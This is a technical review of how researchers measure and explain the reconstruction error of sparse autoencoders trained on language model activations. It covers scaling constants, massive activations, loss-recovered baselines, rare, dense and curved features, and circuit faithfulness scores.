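This control shows that SAEs learn noise very slowly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Any component that is hard to express with a few directions could bend the curve in the same way. The control also shows how a slowly falling error can be mistaken for a constant. Suppose that a noise-like component contributes 0.20 to the FVU at 16,384 latents. With an exponent of −0.04, it would still contribute 0.17 at a million latents. Added to a component that falls much faster, it would look almost flat over the widths that researchers can test, although it would eventually approach zero. In practice, nobody could build a dictionary large enough to remove it, but the error would be reducible in principle, and a better method might remove it with far fewer latents.

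A constant is also hard to estimate from few widths. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *The Geometric Wall* (2026). Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to determine a curve with a constant. If the FVU were 0.30 at 16,384 latents and 0.25 at 131,072, a power law with an exponent of −0.09 and no constant would fit both points exactly, and so would one with an exponent of −0.33 and a constant of 0.20. At 1,048,576 latents, the two curves would predict 0.21 and 0.23, and small flaws in training could easily hide that difference.

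Zaher and colleagues could estimate constants only at the six layers where Gemma Scope offers more widths, including layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. They also tried other formulas, one of which replaces the constant with a second power law. A standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters favoured the constant at five of the six layers. This is modest evidence for a constant, because a very slow second power law gives almost the same curve and the criterion penalizes its extra parameter. Including the constant also changes the fitted exponents. At the three layers from the 2B model, they are between −0.38 and −0.40 with a constant and between −0.12 and −0.23 without one.

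Incomplete training can also make the curve flatten. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE 64 times as wide needs about 15 times as many tokens. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are the furthest from convergence. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same sparsity. Adding latents cannot make the best possible reconstruction worse, so the higher error must come from training.

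Nominal width can also be misleading because some latents die during training, meaning they stop activating. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still active. Their methods reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE, but without such methods the share reached 90%. If dead latents become more common as dictionaries grow, the error will level off regardless of what the activations contain.

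Gao and colleagues also fitted a second formula to their GPT-4 results, for the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing power. As computing power grows without limit, this formula gives an FVU of 0.09. The first formula gives 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.16 for 512. The constants can't both be right, because an SAE trained on a limited budget can't do better than the best SAE trained to convergence. An extrapolated constant can apparently be wrong by a factor of about two, even in a careful study.

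Zaher and colleagues propose that the error may level off at different heights in different layers because the activations lie on surfaces of different curvature. A few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, and the mismatch grows with the curvature. The six layers fit this idea, since within each model the constants were higher in layers whose activations were more strongly curved and spread over more local dimensions. With only three layers per model, chance alone would produce the predicted order in both models once in 36 times.

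Zaher and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces with known shapes. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the differences in error at the largest width, and the number of dimensions for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error, which is unsurprising because the surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and each SAE could use 32 latents at once. They leave open whether the error in real models would persist at unlimited width.

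### When one direction dominates the variance

FVU weights every unit of variance equally, so a direction with enormous variance can determine the score almost by itself. Many language models have such a direction. On a few tokens, often the first in a passage, a handful of the numbers in the activation become far larger than the rest. These are called massive activations, and they seem to give attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, a default target. Because of them, the activations vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied.

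An SAE reconstructs the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, which makes the total error look small. Suppose the variance is 100, with 95 along PC1 and 5 in all other directions combined. If the SAE makes no error along PC1 and has a total mean squared error of 1 across the other directions, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/100, or 1%. But outside PC1, the SAE has missed 1/5, or 20%, of the variance.

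Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". To derive the general formula, write V for the total variance, w₁ for PC1's share of it, E for the mean squared error and E₁ for the part of that error along PC1. Since PC1 is at right angles to all the other directions, the error and the variance both split into two parts that add up:

total FVU = E / V

content FVU = (E − E₁) / ((1 − w₁) × V)

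In their SAEs, E₁ was less than 0.3% of E. Ignoring it gives

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w₁)

The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for every model they measured. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. PC1 holds about 99.89% of the variance in this model, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside PC1 is about 890 times the reported FVU. In GPT-2, PC1 holds 97% and the factor is about 33, so an FVU of 0.4% becomes a content FVU of about 13%. Even in Gemma 2 9B, where PC1 holds 70%, the factor is 3.3.

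Geneticists avoid a similar distortion by adjusting heights for sex before estimating heritability. If men are on average 13 cm taller than women and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 cm, sex accounts for nearly half of the variance in the combined population. A genetic test that identified only a person's sex would seem to explain that share of the variance, but it would explain none of the differences among women or among men.

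This problem affects some published FVUs more than others. Gao and colleagues scaled all activations to the same length, which greatly reduces the weight of the tokens with massive activations. Zaher and colleagues divided each token's error by the squared length of its activation and dropped the top and bottom 5% of the results, because a few tokens would otherwise have dominated the average. Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope 2, a later collection of SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the total FVU.

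Leaving out early tokens, as Engels and colleagues did, helps in some models but not in others. Excluding only the first token of each passage reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

Delisle and Tan also propose a correction called a bypass. They remove the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what is left and add the component back to the SAE's output. A standard SAE reconstructs PC1 by combining latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, and this set of latents differs between training runs. With PC1 removed, the SAE no longer has to use some of its limited number of active latents to reconstruct it. The bypass cut Qwen-2.5-7B's content error by 33.9%, but the other models improved by less than 5%. Inserting the resulting SAE also did up to 44% less damage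 to the model's predictions.

A large remainder is left after the correction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass reduces the unexplained share of the content variance by 33.9%, to about 22%. Across the models tested, the standard SAEs had left 12–33% unexplained, so the bypass leaves more than a tenth even in the best case. These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per activation dimension and 64 active at a time, and wider ones would probably do better. But the apparent success in explaining 99.96% of the variance came almost entirely from a single direction.

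### Loss recovered and its baselines

Researchers can avoid choosing how to weight the variance by measuring how the SAE's errors affect the model's predictions. They replace the original activations with the SAE's copies, run the later layers as usual and check how well the model still predicts text. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

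To turn the result into a percentage, they also need the loss after an ablation, in which they replace the activations with something uninformative:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that is no better than the ablation scores 0%. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, and replacing its activations with the SAE's copy raises the loss to 2.2. If replacing them with zeros gives a loss of 12.0, the SAE recovers (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 4.0, the same SAE recovers (4.0 − 2.2) / (4.0 − 2.0), or 90%.

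The remainder is five times as large with the second baseline, although the SAE is the same and the loss rises by 0.2 in both cases. That rise means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 18%. Zero ablation is an especially easy baseline to beat in the residual stream because it removes everything that the earlier layers have computed, so almost any SAE will score well against it. Its loss of 12.0 is worse than random guessing, since a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

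Gao and colleagues raised this objection, using their own largest SAE as an example. With zero ablation as the baseline, it recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss was about what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They considered this comparison more natural because it describes the damage in terms of a model that somebody could have trained.

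The comparison with training compute has the opposite bias. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a tenfold cut raises it by only about 12%. "98.2% recovered" and "10% of the compute" can both accurately describe the same SAE, and neither percentage is the share of GPT-4's abilities that the SAE preserves. Reporting the losses themselves and the baseline avoids much of the confusion. Studies of circuits face a similar choice of baseline.

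### Variance and behaviour

FVU and the rise in loss often move together. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active latents fixed and changed only the width, the rise in loss followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error. That relationship did not hold across SAE designs or layers. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than older designs did. In GPT-2 small, SAEs at the last two layers had lower reconstruction error than those at the layers just before, but inserting them raised the loss more.

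First tokens are another exception. At the layers where their activations are unusually large, SAEs reconstruct those activations with very low relative error, yet substituting the reconstructions raises the loss more at these tokens than at others. A small percentage of a very large activation may still be a large error for the layers that use it.

The direction of an error matters as well as its length. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wes Gurnee, in which SAE errors raised the loss by more than random changes of the same length. The difference disappeared when other researchers compared SAE errors with changes pointing from one real activation towards another. Changes in arbitrary directions therefore seem to raise the loss less than changes in directions that a model's activations normally take. Two SAE errors of the same length would give the same FVU, even though one could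 be nearly harmless and the other quite damaging.

Delisle and Tan found a similar mismatch inside the SAE's reconstruction. In each of four models, they took the 50 latents whose removal most increased the loss and removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, even though PC1 held at least 93% of the variance in those models. The result partly reflects how these latents cancel one another, so it doesn't mean that the models can do without PC1.

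*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, introduces a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Although the representations of these concepts account for no more than about a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, the model lost the ability to carry out complex reasoning internally when the researchers suppressed them. It could still parse its input and write fluently.

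An SAE with an FVU of 10% could in principle miss all of these representations, or capture them completely and miss only variance that has little effect on the output. The report doesn't imply that SAEs do either, but FVU alone cannot rule out the first. Genetics has a comparable problem, since many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants explain very little of the variation in disease risk.

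A low FVU or a high loss recovered also doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept the SAEs' directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score can therefore come from directions the SAE barely learned, much as a genetic marker can explain variance in a trait without affecting the trait.

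## What the sparse autoencoder error contains

FVU and loss recovered measure how large an SAE's error is, but not where it comes from. The SAE may have failed to learn some features in the activation, or the activation may contain structure that a few active directions cannot express. The SAE can also make mistakes with features it has learned. Researchers have found evidence for all three causes, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

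### Features too rare to learn

In July 2024 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested in an informal note in the company's *Circuits Updates* that most of a language model's features may be too rare for an SAE ever to learn. One SAE had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. The model might therefore have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, nearly all of them much rarer.

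The argument assumes that each place has a feature of its own. Claude might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, which would require far fewer features. A huge number of missing features would also not necessarily make up much of the error. A feature that is present on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, contributes

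p(1 − p)a²

to the variance of the activations. This is half the formula for a genetic variant, because a person carries two copies of most of the genome. Suppose that a typical token has 100 features present, all equally strong, and that the SAE has missed 1.3 billion features, a hundred for each one it found. If each missed feature occurs on one token in a billion, a token has 1.3 of them on average, and together they hold about 1% of the variance. If each occurs on one token in 100 million, they hold about 13%. Nobody has measured these frequencies. Olah himself thought that the rare features would be less important because they are uncommon.

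Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how the error would shrink if rare features were its only source. In their simplest model, each latent captures one feature, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features, and the others leave an error proportional to N^−α. With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in N halves the error. The error keeps falling toward zero as N grows, so in this model rare features produce the power-law part of the fitted error curves but not the constant.

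### Tests with known features

Researchers cannot count the features that an SAE has missed in a real model, because they have no list of the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were present at a time. The most common features occurred in about 6% of the samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. A feature counted as recovered if a latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK design recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

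The features that the TopK SAE missed account for little of its error, so this result supports the rare-feature hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. If the 43% of features it recovered were the most frequent ones, the other 57% would account for only about 1.5% of the variance, but the SAE left 29% unexplained. Most of its error must therefore have come from features whose directions it had learned. Random directions overlap considerably in 100 dimensions, so the SAE probably misjudged which features were present and how strongly.

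SAEs also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number on each token, found 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance.

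*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a more realistic generator. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder reconstructed the artificial activations best, but a different design had the best latents. Shi and colleagues explain that matching pursuit can improve the reconstruction by using the overlap between true feature directions, without finding those directions.

Two tests on trained networks, both reviewed by Shi and colleagues, suggest that SAEs miss features there too. The first used models trained on chess games, whose activations should represent facts about the board. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers scored 0.98 at reading these facts from the activations, while the best SAEs scored 0.48 when each fact had to match a single latent. In the second test, Leask and colleagues took all the latents in a large GPT-2 SAE that had no close match in a smaller one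 and added them to the smaller one. This cut the smaller SAE's mean squared error by about 10%, so it had missed some learnable directions, but most of its error remained.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself rather than the list of features. They suppose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that a few latents cannot capture. The error then has three components:

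SAE error = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error

Introduced error comes from features the SAE has learned but represents imperfectly, for example when a latent points in slightly the wrong direction or has the wrong strength.

They first tested how well a linear regression could predict the error vector from the activation. They chose a matrix **B** and a constant vector to make

**Bx** + constant

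as close as possible to the error on 150,000 tokens, then measured R², the share of variance explained, on another 97,000. Across the SAEs they studied, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. It was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

An error is easy to predict in this way if the SAE consistently ignores certain directions. In the earlier example, an SAE reconstructed (6, 3, 2) as (6, 3, 0). If it always dropped the third number, a matrix that kept only that number would predict every error perfectly.

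The second regression predicted the squared length of the error, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose an activation can contain either or both of two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 3. The activation is then (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), and its squared length is 4, 9 or 13. Twice the first coordinate plus three times the second gives the same values, so a linear formula predicts the squared length perfectly. With more features, overlapping directions and varying strengths, the formula is only approximate. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret a predictable error length as a sign that the error contains many sparse features that the SAE has not yet learned. At most layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity did much worse than the full activation.

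### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues divide the error vector into linear error, which the first regression predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. For SAEs with a fixed L0 in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers had too few SAEs to show a clear trend. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear error.

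In their results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 at 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60. The two kinds of error were about equal there, at roughly 0.155 each. At a million latents, the curve gives about 0.22. If the nonlinear error is still 0.155, it makes up about 70% of the remaining error, and further widening can affect only the other 30%.

Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, while the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. To check this, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, since they knew which latents had produced them. They hid some of the SAE's latents and passed these activations through it, adding random noise either to the input, to imitate a dense part, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part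 correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise.

The method failed, however, on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features. Engels and colleagues suggest that random directions lack the structure of real SAE latents, and other researchers have also found random vectors a poor substitute for activations. But nobody knows whether the features that SAEs haven't learned resemble the ones they have.

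The interpretation is wrong in a simple case of superposition. Suppose two rare features share one dimension by pushing its value in opposite directions, and the SAE has learned only the first. The entire error is then one ordinary unlearned feature. But a linear readout leaves at least half of that feature's variance unexplained, so the regression would count at least half of the error as nonlinear.

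Shi and colleagues point out that the linear part of the error, though predictable, does not have to consist of interpretable features. They also note that the R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates, which have different variances, so an R² of 0.5 does not mean that half of the error's total variance is predictable.

### Checks on the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, a new SAE should explain less of it than of the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on each kind of error, in a case where the two were about equal in size. The new SAEs explained 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error and 46% of the variance of the linear error. Latents from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, as measured by how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict when it would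 be active. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Since the new SAE still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, that error must contain a good deal of sparse structure, which could include both unlearned features and systematic mistakes by the first SAE.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that error's size, though the linear error may have mattered slightly more than its size suggested.

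Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the error with a better encoder. A standard encoder scores all the latents in one step, so a latent can score highly just because its direction overlaps with the direction of a feature that is present. They kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. This cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

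This result is some evidence against the idea that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, because a better choice of latents should then have removed some of it. The SAE could still be the source if its mistakes are in the directions of the latents, which gradient pursuit does not change. Otherwise, the nonlinear error may contain more unlearned features than Engels and colleagues assume.

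SAEs trained on the previous layer and on the components that feed into layer 20 were somewhat more useful, with reconstructions that predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the error is defined as what remains after subtracting that reconstruction. SAEs at earlier points in the model therefore capture some of the information that an SAE misses at a given layer, though most of the error remained unexplained.

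Large SAEs also tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens as small ones, and multiplying the small SAE's errors by a constant predicted much of the variation in the large SAE's errors. If the error came mainly from rare features, we might expect a wider dictionary to fix some tokens completely and leave others unchanged. Engels and colleagues attribute the similarity in errors to the dense part and the introduced error, which change little with width. Rare features could also produce this similarity if some tokens contain far more of them than others, such as tokens in passages full of obscure names.

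### Dense latents

SAEs provide evidence that activations are not entirely sparse. Many have dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers have suspected that these are accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The activations must therefore contain something in the dense latents' directions that SAEs keep learning.

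Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along one line. Some pairs track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or passage. Another pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing that pair changed the uncertainty. Twenty-one dense latents at layer 25 raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that begin with the same letter.

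Other pairs seem to change their meaning with the context. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and asked a second language model which topic the resulting text favoured. The second model was unsure in about 2–5% of cases when it compared the text with examples from the same passage, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. This is hard to reconcile with each direction having one fixed meaning, although the latents might represent something more abstract that nobody has recognized.

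Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, not the error. But if L0 is limited, they can increase the error by leaving fewer active latents for everything else. The 21 letter-related latents made up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, so there were about 105 dense latents in total. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token.

A dense component with enough dimensions would also leave an error. Suppose its variance is spread evenly over 200 dimensions, with a normal distribution in each, and the SAE has a pair of latents for every dimension but can use only 60 latents at once. Even if the SAE used all 60 to represent the component's largest coordinates, it would miss about 22% of the component's variance.

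Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than truly dense features, so dense latents are stronger evidence that a dense component exists than of how large it is.

### Curved features

In some language models, the days of the week lie roughly around a circle. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time on such a circle, it has to approximate each point with the nearest of its directions.

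Take a circle of radius 1 around the average activation, with n latents pointing in evenly spaced directions. If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest latent, the best reconstruction along that latent has length cos θ and leaves a squared error of sin² θ. Points are equally likely to lie anywhere between −π/n and π/n from their nearest latent, so the average error, as a share of the circle's variance, is

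1/2 − (n / 4π) × sin(2π/n)

| Latents around the circle | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the dictionary size cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error on a circle approaches zero as the dictionary grows. If two latents can be active at once, the SAE can reconstruct every point exactly with only four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

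Surfaces with more dimensions are much harder to cover. If n latents cover a curved surface of D dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), so the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/D). Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents for a circle but 32 times as many for a ten-dimensional surface. Over the range of widths that researchers can train, the error from such a surface could look almost constant. Shi and colleagues also stress that curvature alone does not establish a lasting error.

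Curved features could also make an SAE miss rare ones, which would connect the two explanations. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training assigns them wherever they reduce the total loss most. If adding latents to a common curved feature keeps reducing the loss slightly, extra latents may go there instead of to rare features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with one such feature and many simple ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

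Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre, the SAEs placed many latents around a circle, and on some higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider varying strength more realistic, and Olah also argued that a curved feature should be able to shrink towards zero.

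Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents crowded together in Gemma Scope. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional surface, many should point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but few did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, and in the SAE they examined closely, the duplicates were dead. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the problem, at least for low-dimensional features in these SAEs, but they left the general question open.

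In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied curved features in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, including days, years, colours and temperatures. They found that moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use the positions in between. They then trained SAEs of five designs and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each curve, starting with the latent that explained the most variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, and then levelled off.

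The SAEs therefore spread each curve over more latents than necessary. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Only a group of latents together represented the year.

The levelling off in this experiment differs from the constant in the scaling curves. Bhalla and colleagues varied how many latents they counted from an existing dictionary, not the dictionary's width, so their result does not imply that some error would remain in a wider one. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and they note that a good reconstruction necessarily preserves the curve's shape. Their evidence is mainly about how hard it is to interpret the latents individually. The extra latents could still raise the error indirectly, by taking up places in the dictionary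 that other features need.

### Errors made by the fit

An SAE can find the right feature and still reconstruct it badly. Many early SAEs had a penalty proportional to the total activation of their latents, which encouraged the SAE to make every activation too small. If a feature has true strength a and the penalty is λ times the latent's activation z, training minimizes

(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 shrinks to 1.8, and the squared error is 1% of the feature's squared length. A feature of strength 0.3 shrinks to 0.1, and the squared error is 44%. Shrinkage therefore causes a larger relative error in weak features.

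TopK and JumpReLU SAEs do not have this penalty, but Engels and colleagues still found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. Shrinkage could cause this, but so could leaving out part of the activation. If the missing part were at right angles to the rest and held 19% of the squared length, the reconstruction would also be 10% shorter, since √0.81 = 0.9. If the linear error were only shrinkage, its cosine similarity with the activation would be close to 1. It was about 0.5, so most of the linear error must be something else.

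Dead latents also add to the error, since an SAE that kept them active could use them to learn more features.

To distinguish error caused by the dictionary from error caused by the encoder, researchers at Google DeepMind kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs, discarded the encoders and used gradient pursuit to choose the latents. The reconstructions recovered more of the model's loss at the same L0, which means part of the original error came from the encoders. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly under the same procedure, so the improvement depended on directions the SAEs had learned.

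The best dictionary in the main comparison came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the researchers then allowed far fewer active latents. Training with a strict limit on active latents may therefore produce worse directions as well as a larger immediate error. The main comparison used a one-layer model, though the researchers reported similar results for larger models. In the later test on Gemma 2 9B, gradient pursuit reduced the FVU by only 3–5%, so the encoder seems to be a minor source of error there.

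### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

In Wes Gurnee's 2024 analysis, SAE reconstructions at every layer of the model changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same length as the SAE error. Shrinkage did not account for the difference. SAEs appeared to be missing something especially important to the model.

But much of a completely random change to an activation lies in directions where real activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to many of those directions. A fairer comparison uses random changes that resemble the differences between real activations.

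The first attempt at such a control moved an activation **x** part of the way towards another activation **y**. If t is the fraction of the distance, the result is

(1 − t)**x** + t**y**

This adds some of **y** but also removes some of **x**, so it mixes the effect of a new direction with that of weakening the original activation. Lee (2024) identified this subtraction as a flaw and proposed a baseline without it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used that baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and found that SAE errors no longer had an abnormally large effect.

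The improved control removes the evidence that SAEs miss something *especially* important, but their errors still change the model's predictions much more than completely random changes do. This suggests that the errors lie largely in directions the model uses. Either an unlearned feature or a learned feature reconstructed with the wrong strength would have this effect.

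## The behaviour that circuits fail to reproduce

Because SAE errors change a model's predictions, researchers also look for a remainder in the model's behaviour. They pick a task, propose a circuit for it, disable the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit performs the task alone. The circuit's remainder is the performance lost.

### How researchers score a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers need a measure of how well the model does the task. They often use a difference in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. After "The parents", for example, a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is".

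The usual way to disable a component is mean ablation, which replaces its activation with its average over the task's prompts. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the intact model, m(C) for that of the circuit with everything else ablated, and m(∅) for that of the model with every component ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the intact model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%. The formula has the same form as the one for loss recovered, and the result depends on the choice of ablation for the same reason. Researchers also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, the faithfulness of the remainder should be about zero.

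A well-known example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The logit difference between the two names, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged 3.56 in the intact model and 3.10 in the circuit, or 87% as much. At these averages, the intact model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and the circuit about 22 times.

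Later work made the 87% harder to interpret. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that such scores vary greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They concluded that the scores reflect these choices as well as the circuit.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a simple case. Suppose a part of the model outside the circuit produces the same nonzero output on every prompt in the task. Setting that output to zero removes something the circuit relies on, so the circuit scores badly. Replacing it with the same part's output on another prompt changes nothing, so the same circuit scores well. Mean ablation would also change nothing.

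Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. Mean ablation gives the circuit everything that the prompts have in common, so its score covers only what differs between prompts. Heritability similarly leaves out genes that everyone shares.

Average faithfulness also depends on how researchers average over prompts. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report on preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt. If the intact model barely prefers the right answer, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large. For example, if the model scores 0.2, the ablated model 0.1 and the circuit 0.6, faithfulness is 500%. If nine other prompts each scored 40%, adding this one would raise the average to 86%.

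The project's circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833 on 50,538 prompts. On the 16,433 prompts where the model clearly preferred the right answer, the average was only 0.526. This average describes the circuit poorly, because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Selecting prompts with a high m(M) could also lower the ratio by itself, so 0.526 may be too low.

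### Removing the error nodes

Circuits of attention heads are hard to interpret because one head can do many unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately, using units called neurons.

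At each of these places, the original activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus its error. Marks and colleagues therefore treated the error as another component, called an error node. With all the latents and error nodes in place, the model behaves exactly as before. An error node is much larger than a latent because it holds a whole vector with everything the SAE missed there. Nobody can say what that vector represents.

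They tested these circuits on verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, including ones that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", which need a singular verb. On average, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance. But for sentences like this one, a circuit small enough to study by hand, with 86 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, leaving 79% of the performance unexplained. The circuit still showed a plausible mechanism, in which some latents detect whether the subject is plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause.

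When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, they severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) reports consistent results, and the AI Safety Camp project found the same pattern in the larger Gemma 2 2B.

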